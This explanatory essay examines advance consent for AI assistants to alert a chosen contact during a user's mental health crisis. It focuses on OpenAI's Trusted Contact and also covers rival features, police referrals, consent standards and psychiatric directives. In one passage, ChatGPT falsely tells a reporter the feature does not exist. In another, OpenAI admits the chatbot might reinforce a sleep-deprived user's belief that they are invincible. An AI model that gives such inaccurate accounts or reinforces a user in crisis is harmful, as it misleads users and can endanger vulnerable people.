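# Advance consent for an AI system to act on a user's behalf during a crisis

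## The arrangement and how ChatGPT's version works

Advance consent is permission a person gives now for a later act, under stated conditions, when they may be unable to give or refuse permission. Patients give it when they write down what treatment they want in case they can no longer speak for themselves. People can now give a form of it to an AI assistant by naming, while they are well, someone for it to contact if they later have a mental health crisis and cannot or will not ask for help. The main working example is Trusted Contact, an optional feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2026.

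Ana, an invented user, has bipolar disorder, in which periods of depression alternate with periods of mania. During mania, a person may barely sleep, spend money they do not have and feel better than they have in months. Ana has been through this before and knows her early signs. While she is well, she tells her AI assistant to message her sister if she stops sleeping and starts making large payments. The assistant has access to her phone and bank account, so it has some way of detecting both. Some weeks later, Ana has hardly slept for three nights and has made several large payments. At 2 a.m. she remembers the instruction and orders the assistant not to send anything. She writes that she is fine and that her sister will only make a fuss.

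So the assistant has two instructions from the same person, and it cannot follow both.

Any arrangement like Ana's has several parts. Ana is the *user*. The *provider* is the company that runs the assistant and employs any human reviewers. Her sister is the *contact person*. The *trigger* is the sign, or combination of signs, that starts the agreed action. Ana chose a combination because one bad night or one expensive purchase means little in her life. Someone or something must judge whether the trigger has occurred. Ana's assistant does this alone, but a provider could give the job to an employee, and a more elaborate scheme could give it to a doctor. The *mandate* is the list of things the assistant may do, and the information it may disclose, once the trigger occurs. Ana's mandate is one message to one person, and she left open whether it may mention the payments. The user must also be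 able to cancel the advance consent, before or during a crisis, which is called *withdrawal*. Ana made no provision for this, which did not seem to matter when she set up the arrangement.

A trigger can also fire when the user is not in the condition they had in mind when they consented, which is a *false alarm*. If Ana were moving house, she might well be up at 2 a.m. several nights running and paying a landlord and a removal firm without being manic.

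Three more terms come from medicine and law. *Decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. Ana might lack it for a large loan tonight but have it for choosing what to eat, and she might have it for the loan again in two weeks. A *psychiatric advance directive* is a document in which a person states, while well, how they want to be treated in a future mental health crisis. A *self-binding directive* is an advance directive that asks others to override the person's own later refusal. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release as they passed the Sirens. It is unclear whether Ana made a self-binding directive, because she named the signs and the message but never told the assistant what to do if she objected.

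### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature handles the same parts of the arrangement differently. The fullest accounts of it are the launch announcement, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026), and the main help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

To invite a trusted contact, the user opens the settings menu, enters the person's name, email address and, if possible, phone number, and ticks a consent box, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. Each account can have only one contact. Both people must be at least 18 (19 in South Korea), and the account must be personal, since OpenAI does not offer the feature in its business and education workspaces. OpenAI sends the invitation by email, text message, WhatsApp or inside the app. The invitation explains the role and includes the user's name and email address. The contact does not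 need a ChatGPT account. OpenAI advises users to talk to the person first and supplies sample sentences, including one explaining that an alert would mean the user could use a check-in.

The contact person has one week to accept, and the feature stays off until they do, so a user who signs up on a bad night has no protection from it in the meantime. The feature requires consent from both the user and the contact person, whereas Ana's sister never agreed to Ana's instruction. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, a contact person who actively declines cannot receive another invitation from the same user. OpenAI tells the user that the person is unable to take the role but doesn't say why, which spares the contact person an awkward conversation.

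Once the feature is on, automated monitoring looks for conversations in which the user may be talking about suicide. Both the announcement and the help page describe the threshold only as a "serious safety concern". OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told the American public broadcaster NPR that the company trains ChatGPT to pick up indirect cues that emerge over time (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). The software therefore does not depend on an open statement of intent. OpenAI has also described "safety summaries", which give the chatbot relevant context from earlier conversations when it replies.

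If the monitoring flags a conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact person, encourages the user to reach out to that person directly, and suggests a few opening lines. OpenAI promises that no human will review the conversation and no alert will go out unless the user has received this warning. This matters for consent because the user knows the permission they gave is about to take effect and has a chance to call the contact person first.

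A small, specially trained team then reviews the situation and decides whether it may indicate a serious safety concern. Nothing reaches the contact person without this review. OpenAI aims to finish it in under an hour but does not guarantee this. An hour is quick for human review on a service with hundreds of millions of users, but slow for someone in immediate danger. OpenAI tells users that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that they should not rely on it alone.

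If the reviewers are concerned, the contact person gets a short notice by email, text or WhatsApp, or in the app. OpenAI's published sample names the user and says they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. It asks the contact person to reach out and adds that the system may have misread the conversation. It includes no quotations from the chat and no transcript. The announcement also mentions a link to expert guidance on how to talk with the user.

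A contact person therefore cannot tell from the notice whether the user described a plan for tonight or had a bleak half hour that has already passed, and has to ask. In *Being someone's trusted contact*, OpenAI recommends asking plainly about suicide and says research shows that the question does not increase suicidal thoughts. It also advises trying another channel or another trusted person if the user doesn't answer, and calling the emergency services if the contact person believes the danger is immediate. OpenAI assures contact people that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe, which is presumably a relief to read when accepting the invitation but harder to feel when the user isn't answering the phone at midnight.

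The user can remove the contact person in settings at any time, and the contact person then receives a brief note that they no longer have the role. If the contact person's phone number changes, the user has to remove them and invite them again. The contact person then has another week to accept, and the user has no active contact in the meantime. A contact person who has accepted the role and wants to leave has to write to OpenAI's support staff, and the removal may take up to a week to take effect.

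### From "severe cases" to suicide

About eight months before the launch, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that it was considering an opt-in that would let ChatGPT contact a person the user had named, though only "in severe cases". It also proposed a milder option, one-click messages or calls to saved contacts with suggested wording, with the user still making contact themselves. The finished product keeps parts of both, since the warning with its conversation starters comes before the alert.

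OpenAI issued the statement, which referred to "recent heartbreaking cases", in the same month that a lawsuit made public the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user. In September it introduced parental controls, which include alerts to parents, and it later described Trusted Contact as extending those alerts to adult users. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which OpenAI published in October, gives data on distress among its users. NPR estimates from those data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT.

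On 27 February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) promised that adults would "soon" be able to designate someone to receive notifications when the user "may need additional support". The same post gave an update on the mental health lawsuits against OpenAI, which a court had just coordinated into a single proceeding in California. The criterion for sending notifications was broad, and Futurism, a technology news site that had counted at least thirteen consumer safety suits by then, asked whether a user would have to declare an intention to hurt themselves or someone else, or whether signs of mania, delusion or psychosis would be enough. The site thought the feature could be especially useful to people with a diagnosed illness who know that heavy chatbot use might go badly for them. It had reported on several users who had managed an illness for years before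 a crisis that involved ChatGPT.

Those are people in Ana's position, and the product released in May was not built around their problem. OpenAI's announcement refers to users who may have discussed harming themselves, while its help page refers to suicide. Some people injure themselves with no wish to die, so a reader of the announcement could expect an alert in cases that the help page does not clearly cover. OpenAI probably used the looser word in the announcement and the tighter one in the instructions from the start, rather than narrowing the feature after launch. An early article on the feature, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety*, already quotes a sample notice with the word "suicide" in it.

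In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI described a case close to mania, in which a user who has not slept for two nights concludes that they are invincible and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock. The company admitted that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and might even reinforce the idea. It planned to have ChatGPT explain the risks of sleep deprivation and recommend rest. The proposal to reach a designated contact appears later in the statement, and OpenAI did not connect it to this example.

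### Who hears about it

A scheme based on advance consent can only help people who learn about it before a crisis. In September 2026, the NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee tried to find out how ChatGPT users would learn about Trusted Contact. She used ChatGPT herself but had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users she asked. Her colleague Megan Lim, a producer who had never used the chatbot, then installed the app and created an account. Sign-up included a choice of voice but no mention of Trusted Contact.

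Lim then asked about the feature by name. The chatbot first replied that it saw no such general feature and that she might be thinking of another app. It described the feature correctly only after Chatterjee insisted that she meant ChatGPT. The user has to set up a contact in settings beforehand, or there is nobody to notify.

This was a single attempt by one new user, and the exchange seems to have taken place by voice. Raila told NPR that Trusted Contact is not yet available in ChatGPT's voice mode, though the company is working on it. The false denial may therefore be a fault of voice mode, and a typed question might have gone better. On its help page, OpenAI does invite users to ask ChatGPT to check the status of their contact. The lack of any mention of the feature at sign-up is stronger evidence, since it matches what Chatterjee heard from existing users. Raila said that OpenAI had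 seen "good adoption" but gave no enrollment figures, so outsiders cannot judge how much this lack of mention matters.

Raila said the chatbot "may" tell users to set up a contact when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress in what they type. Help at that moment is better than none, but the consent is hardly given in advance if the user is already in a crisis. The contact also still has to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the feature when they are not yet in an emergency.

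The psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried the sign-up and found the steps simple and the language mostly easy to follow, though she thought it might have been harder if she had been very upset. Whiteside runs Now Matters Now, a suicide prevention non-profit with peer support groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. Earlier in 2026 she and her colleagues held focus groups with these people about chatbots. The participants wanted a trusted-contact option they could set up in advance, "while they were thinking clearly".

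This is the closest thing to evidence that the people concerned want such an arrangement. But Whiteside told NPR that the participants wanted somebody *they* could reach out to under great stress or when suicidal thoughts became overwhelming. That fits the one-click message of August 2025 at least as well as it fits an alert that a company sends. The participants had also joined a peer group already, so they knew from experience that talking to another person can help. Whiteside thought the feature might suit people like them in particular.

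Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may not respond to a chatbot's nudge to name a contact. She added that people who are seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others. A bot also cannot replace the work a trained clinician does with a patient to choose the contacts. Lockman still called the feature another opportunity for human support and connection. Futurism had written in March that some users tell ChatGPT things precisely because they do not want to tell a person. Naming a contact would defeat that purpose. If both are right, the feature will mostly enrol people who already find it fairly easy to ask for help.

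OpenAI appears to have announced no change to Trusted Contact between NPR's story and early December 2026. During that time, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on failures of the related alerts for parents.

### What other companies offer adults

None of OpenAI's main competitors seems to let adults choose someone to be alerted in a crisis. Anthropic comes closest to offering a way to prepare in advance. When a conversation with its assistant Claude touches on suicide or self-harm, a separate detection system may show a banner with helplines and a link to a safety plan, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. If the user dismisses the banner, it stays away for about two hours. The non-profit Koko provides the safety plan, which takes about five minutes to make and records the user's warning signs, things that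 help them cope, people they can reach out to and ways to make their surroundings safer. Anthropic recommends that users make the plan when they are "feeling a little steadier".

Ana did much of this on her calm afternoon, when she wrote down her signs and a name. But Koko doesn't see the user's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic doesn't describe notifying anyone the user has listed, so the person in crisis has to remember the plan, open it and make the call themselves. This means nobody can misuse the plan or send an alert the user would now refuse, but the plan won't help on a night when the user doesn't intend to open it.

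Google's approach requires no preparation. When a conversation signals a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, Gemini shows a "one-touch" card that lets the user reach a hotline by phone, chat, text or the web (Tolomia, 2026, *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot*). Once the user has used the card, it stays on the screen as the conversation continues. Alongside this change, Google announced $30 million for crisis helplines around the world (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026, *An update on our mental health work*). The user decides in the moment whether to contact a hotline, and Google does not notify anyone the user chose beforehand.

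Meta is taking a different approach, in which a third party learns of the crisis but the user does not choose who that is. In July 2026 it announced alerts to parents and an emergency response feature, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026). The emergency feature, still in development, could contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It would cover both adults and teenagers, according to iGeeksBlog's *Meta AI can now alert parents when teens discuss self-harm*.

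### Where Trusted Contact parts from Ana's instruction

If Ana had used Trusted Contact for her purpose, and her sister had accepted the invitation within the week, the two arrangements would compare as follows.

| Part | Ana's instruction | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Contact person | Her sister, who has not been asked | One adult, who must accept within a week |
| Trigger | Lost sleep together with large payments | Talk of suicide that signals a serious safety concern |
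| Who judges | The assistant alone | Monitoring software, then human reviewers |
| Mandate | A message, contents left open | A brief notice in OpenAI's wording, without chat details |
| Warning to the user | Not mentioned | Always, before any human review |
| Way out | Not mentioned | Removal in settings at any time |

Trusted Contact would probably do nothing during Ana's three sleepless nights, because she is elated and busy and is not talking about suicide. She can choose who hears from OpenAI, but not what they hear or which signs should count, so the feature can't use her knowledge of her own illness, the most valuable thing she brought to the arrangement. If her mood turned and she began to write about dying, the feature could well alert her sister, but for a different reason from the one Ana had in mind.

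OpenAI's reviewers assess how dangerous the situation looks, but no one in the procedure checks whether the user has decision-making capacity. A user may be thinking about suicide and still be able to understand and weigh a decision about whom to tell, and their contact will get the notice anyway. Another user may be too ill to understand a bank loan but say nothing that the monitoring would flag.

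To give her 2 a.m. order under Trusted Contact, Ana would open the settings and remove her sister. OpenAI describes no test she would have to pass first, and her sister would learn only that she no longer has the role. The product therefore relies on advance consent without self-binding. This has the great merit that OpenAI never has to tell a protesting adult that her present wishes do not count, but someone who wanted protection against those wishes would need a different arrangement.

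OpenAI has other tools that come closer to what Ana asked for, though it did not make them for crises. Its statement *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (29 September 2026) describes "dots", always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. The user sets goals and decides what a dot may do without asking, partly through "Custom Rules", and a separate check runs before a dot acts. Ana could try to write her instruction as such a rule, with her own signs and her own message. She would lose the safeguards that come with Trusted Contact, including her sister's acceptance, the promised warning and the trained reviewers. She could presumably also rewrite the rule during a crisis.

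ChatGPT's scheduled tasks are a simpler version of the same arrangement. Since 25 August 2026, Plus and Pro users have been able to set tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. If Ana's bank emails her about every large payment, those emails would serve as half of her trigger. But any action that requires approval pauses until the user has reviewed it. If messaging her sister counts as such an action, the task would wait for Ana's approval, which she would refuse at 2 a.m.

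## Contact with and without consent

At 2 a.m. Ana refuses to let the assistant message her sister, so anyone who sends the message anyway needs a justification other than her current consent. Companies and crisis services contact others about a user on five grounds. The user may ask for it at the time or may have agreed to it earlier. A parent may have agreed on behalf of a minor. The provider may have given itself permission in its policy. Or someone may decide that an emergency justifies contact regardless of what the user wants.

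### The user asks, now or in advance

When OpenAI's systems detect possible distress, ChatGPT may show a small message such as "Help is available" with one-click access to a local helpline, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. The user decides whether to contact the helpline and does not have to give a name. OpenAI does not pass on the conversation, and the counsellor cannot see the user's account. The user clearly consents to the contact but may not expect everything that can follow from it. OpenAI warns that some helplines make exceptions to confidentiality when a caller is in immediate, clear danger. The counsellor will try to work with the caller first but may then involve the emergency services, even if the caller wanted only a conversation.

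Trusted Contact relies on consent given in advance. Months may pass between when a user names a contact and when OpenAI sends the notice, and the user does not have to ask for anything at that point.

### Parents who agree for a minor

A parent can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's. If OpenAI's software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent by email, text, push notification or all three, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The parent cannot read the conversations. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The failures that Chakarian covered show that a parent's agreement does not guarantee an alert.

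Meta started similar alerts on 16 July 2026 for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* describes an AI system that looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and promises that a person will check every flagged chat before an alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway. It accepts that some parents will be frightened for no good reason, but doesn't estimate how many. OpenAI describes its alerts as rare, so the two companies seem to have made different choices about false alarms.

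Google may also be preparing to notify parents when their children discuss self-harm with Gemini. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, reported on unreleased text in Google's Android app that tells a child their parent will hear about chats "related to hurting yourself". Features found in unreleased code do not always launch. Schenck wondered whether the warning would stop teenagers from mentioning self-harm to Gemini, which would leave their parents knowing no more than before.

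In all three designs, the parent decides. The teenager may get an explanation but has no veto. OpenAI already gives parents this kind of authority by requiring 13- to 17-year-olds to have a parent's consent to use ChatGPT, a rule mentioned by ABC News. None of this applies to adults like Ana, because no one has a parent's authority over her.

### Threats to other people

OpenAI's policy is to report some users to the police without asking for their consent. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They pass the most worrying cases to colleagues who investigate and rate the risk against structured criteria. If the investigation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

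A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, made the threshold for these reports a political issue in Canada. In June 2025, OpenAI's software had flagged the future attacker's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers examined the account and the company banned it, but OpenAI did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained this in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 26 February. OpenAI found a second account belonging to the attacker only after the attacker's name became public.

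OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time to meet them, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. According to O'Leary, the company had brought in the experts several months before the letter, so the change began before the ministers complained. After the shooting, OpenAI promised to go further and to give the Canadian police a direct point of contact.

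OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no breakdown by country or outcome and no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the looser criteria raised the number. To show that referrals disrupt violent plans, OpenAI linked to a news report about a farmer in Brazil. The authorities there allege that for two months he wrote to ChatGPT about killing his son, who was eight, and about attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His detention must have begun in June, before the quarter OpenAI was counting. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over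 the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

Users accept OpenAI's policies when they open an account, though few people would call that consent to a police report. The justification for reporting doesn't depend on the farmer's consent, because his son was the one at risk, and a father cannot give up his child's safety to keep his own chats private.

### Help that nobody asked for

An emergency is harder to use as a justification for acting without consent when the person in danger is also the one refusing help, but crisis lines have long used it this way. In an *active rescue*, a counsellor sends emergency services to someone who has not consented, as a last resort after other support has failed. Crisis Text Line, an American service, does this 28 times a day on average, according to a 2020 article cited in *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (Pendse,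 Stapleton and colleagues, 2024). The practice rests on the legal doctrine of *parens patriae*, under which the state may decide for people it considers unable to act in their own interest.

Facebook similarly uses software to scan posts for signs of suicide risk, and it can ask the emergency services for a *wellness check*, a visit to find out whether someone is safe. Pendse and colleagues report 1,000 checks for 2018. Meta reports more than 19,000 referrals in 2025 across Facebook and Instagram. We can't calculate a reliable growth rate from these figures because they cover different platforms and may not count the same thing. The 2025 figure is about 52 referrals a day, nearly twice the rate at Crisis Text Line.

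Someone who texts a crisis line at least knows what kind of service they are contacting. Pendse and colleagues retell a story from a book by Rob Wipond about a woman who mentioned suicidal thoughts in a private Facebook group for separated and divorced women. The police came to her door at midnight, and she never learned how or why. The researchers found hardly any other published information on how platforms decide to send such welfare checks. A count of visits alone also can't show how many of the people visited were in danger, or how many were glad of the visit afterwards.

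Until now, Meta has acted on posts, which users chose to show to at least a few other people. The emergency feature it is building for Meta AI would extend the practice to private chats, which have no such audience.

Advance consent is the only one of these grounds that would permit a message to Ana's sister. Ana is an adult and is not asking for help. She has not threatened anyone, and three nights of spending are not an imminent danger to life.

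### Whether OpenAI reports self-harm to the police

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because ChatGPT conversations are so private. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported the same position a week later. According to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would be "very reasonable" to alert the authorities when a minor is at risk and the parents cannot be reached. He said the change was not final.

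When OpenAI set out its policy in April 2026, it neither repeated nor withdrew the August statement. It mentioned the police only in connection with harm to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it listed crisis resources, alerts to parents and the coming Trusted Contact feature. OpenAI presented the 200 referrals as a way of disrupting violent plans but did not break them down, so it is unclear whether any involved self-harm. On the Trusted Contact help page, OpenAI also says it may share information related to trusted contacts with the authorities when necessary for safety.

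OpenAI probably still does not report adults to the police for talking about suicide, but it last explicitly confirmed this more than a year ago. Altman's remark makes the policy for minors less certain.

### What makes a yes valid

Pendse and colleagues borrow a standard called *affirmative consent*, under which a company must ask for and earn approval before it acts. They say consent should be voluntary, informed, reversible, specific and unburdensome. They write about mental health data, but their conditions also fit an alert to a contact person, because the alert discloses such data. Trusted Contact, which users switch on in a settings page, is a good test case for these conditions.

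The alert does well on the *voluntary* criterion, because users have to look for the setting and ChatGPT works the same without it. But users opt in only to the alert. Any user may see the helpline message, so OpenAI's systems must also look for distress in the chats of people who never opted in. Pendse and colleagues object to this practice on other platforms, where people in distress do not choose to have software analyse what they write and may not know that it does.

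It is less clear whether the consent is *informed*. A user can read a sample notice beforehand, and OpenAI admits that its systems make mistakes. But the announcement and the help page contain no figures on how often notices go out or how many are false alarms. Someone whose bleak jokes about death could trigger a false alarm would want those figures before naming a contact.

The user can remove the contact at any time, so the consent is *reversible* for future notices, but nobody can recall a notice the contact has already read. The consent is also *specific*, since it covers one person, one subject and one short message, far less than a clause in the terms of service would. OpenAI set those limits, though, and Ana could only accept or decline them.

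Pendse and colleagues define the last condition, "unburdensome", as not feeling a burden to consent "when they would rather say no". This doesn't require signing up to be easy. A settings page easily meets the condition, because people who are never asked feel no pressure to agree. But people who would rather say yes have to learn that the feature exists, find it, enter someone's details and wait. A feature could therefore meet this condition fully while almost nobody used it.

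Munmun De Choudhury, who co-wrote the paper, praised Trusted Contact in OpenAI's launch announcement as a step towards "human empowerment". De Choudhury is a member of OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, so this is not an outside opinion, and the comment does not mention the five conditions.

### Acting without a yes

One argument for acting without consent is that death is irreversible, while someone who survives can complain about an unwanted visit or leave the service. A suicidal crisis may also impair a person's judgement about whether to refuse help. And the people most at risk may never opt in, if those who do are mostly people who already find it fairly easy to ask for help. Pendse and colleagues quote crisis-line standards from 2006 and 2010 that call for "aggressive intervention" to keep a suicidal person alive, whether or not the person is willing or able to consent.

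Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, do not go this far. They criticise companies whose chatbots respond to a crisis with a stock hotline referral to limit liability, and they want chatbots to respect users' agency. They also think a chatbot should recommend emergency care, where appropriate, "even when users push back", but this still leaves the decision to the user. They cite a survey of American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, most of whom wanted as much help as possible, including referrals elsewhere, and worried less about harm. This is some evidence that people in crisis want more help than they get, but someone who wants a referral may not want the company to make the call. Several of the paper's authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which has its own chatbot.

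Opponents reply that acting without consent makes people less willing to speak openly. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which people who had used suicide hotlines named the lack of clear information about active rescue as a core reason they could not be honest about how suicidal they were. Police visits have also injured and killed people in crisis.

The number of people at risk also makes it hard to send help to all of them. OpenAI's data imply that over 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). In 2025, Altman feared that as many as 1,500 people a week might die by suicide after talking to ChatGPT about it. These figures suggest roughly one death for every 900 people who show explicit signs. This ratio is very rough, since Altman was guessing, the figures come from different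 times, and some of those who die may never say anything explicit. Meta makes 19,000 referrals a year, or about 365 a week, so a provider that sent help to everyone in OpenAI's category would have to make thousands of times as many. Human reviewers can pick out the gravest cases, but a threshold strict enough to keep the number of referrals manageable will probably miss many of the people who die.

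Most of the other 899 people are in distress, so they are not false alarms in the ordinary sense. Many might welcome a call from a friend, but not a visit from the police. Both sides tend to overlook that without advance consent, the provider has no named contact. It doesn't know whom the user trusts, so it can only call the emergency services or guess whom to contact.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Rottenberg, a former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word depression. Neither they nor her best friend knew how bad it was, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. She had been confiding in ChatGPT, in the role of a therapist called Harry. Months after her death, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found the conversation, which was nearly 1,800 pages long.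 ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but NPR could not establish whether she contacted it.

It's hard not to wish that someone had phoned her mother. Several people close to her would have acted had they known, and the chat log contained what they needed to know. An opt-in alert might well not have helped her. Trusted Contact was still fifteen months away, and she had hidden this from her therapist, so she had little reason to set up an alert to her family. She might have named someone if asked the summer before, when she was travelling and climbing Kilimanjaro. Nobody can know that, but the possibility is a reason to ask people early, before they have something to hide.

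Opponents of alerts argue that they deter disclosure, and if Rottenberg had known that OpenAI might alert someone, she might have told Harry nothing. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If Reiley is right, Rottenberg might have turned back to those people had she trusted Harry a little less, and deterring her from confiding in it would have done some good. But if Reiley is wrong, the possibility of an alert would have taken away the one place where Rottenberg spoke freely. One case can't show which is true, and the answer may differ from person to person.

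People who hear this story know that she died, but a reviewer in January 2025 would have seen one deeply distressed user among a great many, with no relative's number to call. Her death therefore supports a narrow exception for cases where the danger looks imminent to a trained human reader. It gives much less support to a general power to contact people, which would mostly affect users who were not going to die.

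### What an empty setting means

Nobody offered Rottenberg an alert, so she never refused one. Many ChatGPT users today may be in the same position even though the Trusted Contact feature exists, since NPR found no mention of it at sign-up. A user without a contact may never have heard of the feature, may have put off setting it up, may have nobody to name, or may have decided against it. OpenAI records invitations that expired or that the other person declined, so it can identify users who tried to add a contact, but it has no obvious way to tell the rest apart.

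Not opting in is neither refusal nor permission. Pendse and colleagues propose that a service should collect no data from a user who has left no directive. Under the same rule for alerts, a user's failure to object would not entitle a provider to write to the user's friends. The rule would not settle whether an emergency justifies calling an ambulance. Even in an emergency, a refusal should weigh more than silence. Someone who has read what the feature does and answered no has given the provider a reason not to intervene, though perhaps not a decisive one when a life is in danger.

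An opt-out would switch alerts on for everyone who did not object. This cannot work for Trusted Contact, because the user has to name a contact and that person has to accept. It could work for calls to the emergency services, which don't require the user to name anyone. The UK's National Health Service uses an opt-out for some uses of patient data beyond a patient's own care, and some countries use one for organ donation. Pendse and colleagues note that experts dispute whether such schemes amount to consent at all. A patient who overlooks the opt-out notice loses some privacy, while a chatbot user who overlooks it may get an unexpected visit from the police. Meta mentioned no way to opt out when it announced its plan for Meta AI, so the plan seems to rely on the emergency alone as its justification.

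The remaining option is to make every user choose at sign-up. Holly Wilcox wants all users to hear of the feature before an emergency, which lends some support to this option. It would also get an answer from users who would otherwise not state a preference. But the answers might be unreliable, because many people who open an account for help with a letter or an exam will click whatever gets them to the chat fastest, and others sign up when they are already in crisis. Pendse and colleagues doubt that a single question at the start is enough. They favour consent as a continuing dialogue, though they warn that repeated requests can put people off seeking support.

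A third answer, "ask me later", with one or two reminders over the following months, would partly address this worry. Reminders would also reach existing users, who would miss a question asked only at sign-up. Of the three defaults, this seems the best for adults, because the provider asks people like Rottenberg while they may still be willing to name someone, and assumes nothing about those who would rather not. A provider may have its own reason not to ask, since a recorded no would make it harder to defend contacting someone in a later emergency.

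A question at sign-up also has to be short. Ana could tick yes and name her sister in a minute, but she would need more time to describe her early warning signs and what her sister should do about them, and probably someone to talk it over with.

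## Psychiatric advance directives and Ulysses contracts

Psychiatric patients have been writing down their warning signs and instructions for decades, often with help, and researchers have tracked what happened to the documents. Ana could make any of three kinds before her next episode.

A psychiatric advance directive is the simplest option, because a patient could write and sign it alone. She might name the drug she tolerates best, a hospital to avoid and a person to notify, and her wishes would take effect once she lacked decision-making capacity. Her psychiatrist would not have to agree with the directive or even know about it, which makes it easier to write but is a problem when she needs it.

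To make a *joint crisis plan*, Ana and her clinicians would meet at least once to agree on her signs of relapse, the treatments she prefers and the people to call, and both sides would sign. A mental health professional from outside the team helps them reach agreement, as Lasalvia, Patuzzo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Advance statements in mental healthcare*. The plan may have no legal force, but her clinicians would know it exists because they helped negotiate it.

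To make a self-binding directive, Ana would also need her treatment team. In it she would consent to hospital admission or treatment against her will during a future crisis, and she could not revoke that consent in the circumstances for which she gave it. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022), these two features distinguish it from the other documents. Ana made her instruction to the assistant the way people make an ordinary directive, alone and in one afternoon.

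A no-suicide contract is something else again: the patient promises a clinician not to attempt suicide, and nobody gains permission to do anything.

Ulysses had an easier planning problem than Ana. He wanted to hear the Sirens and survive, he knew roughly where they were, and his crew could untie him once the ship had passed. A manic episode has no such clear start or end, so someone has to decide that it has begun, often while the patient denies it, and later that it is over.

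### Fifty years, one Dutch law

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) write in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* that advocates have promoted these directives since the 1970s as a way to limit the damage from severe episodic illness. The idea grew out of patients' experience of being treated too late. Some places in Europe, North America and Australasia have since allowed for self-binding directives in law, but few have gone as far as the Netherlands, which introduced provisions in 2008 and replaced them in January 2020 with a new law on compulsory care.

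Under the Dutch law, patients must be at least 16 and write the directive with the professional who treats them, and an independent physician must confirm that they have capacity. The directive must state when compulsory treatment should start, what it should consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) compare three countries in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* and note that even with a signed directive, treatment still needs legal authorisation, which can take more than four weeks. By then, Ana could have spent everything she has.

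Very few Dutch patients have completed a directive under the law, and clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one, according to an interview study by van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

In Germany, professionals must honour a specific refusal in a valid directive even if they think it is bad for the patient, whereas those in US states and parts of Australia may override one for medical reasons, according to *The Content of Psychiatric Advance Directives*. German patients can also consent to treatment in advance, but Potthoff and colleagues find no explicit provision for self-binding in German law. Scholten and colleagues go further, concluding that a patient such as Ana cannot instruct professionals to treat her by force under conditions she has set herself, because treatment against her present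 wishes must always meet the general legal criteria for involuntary treatment.

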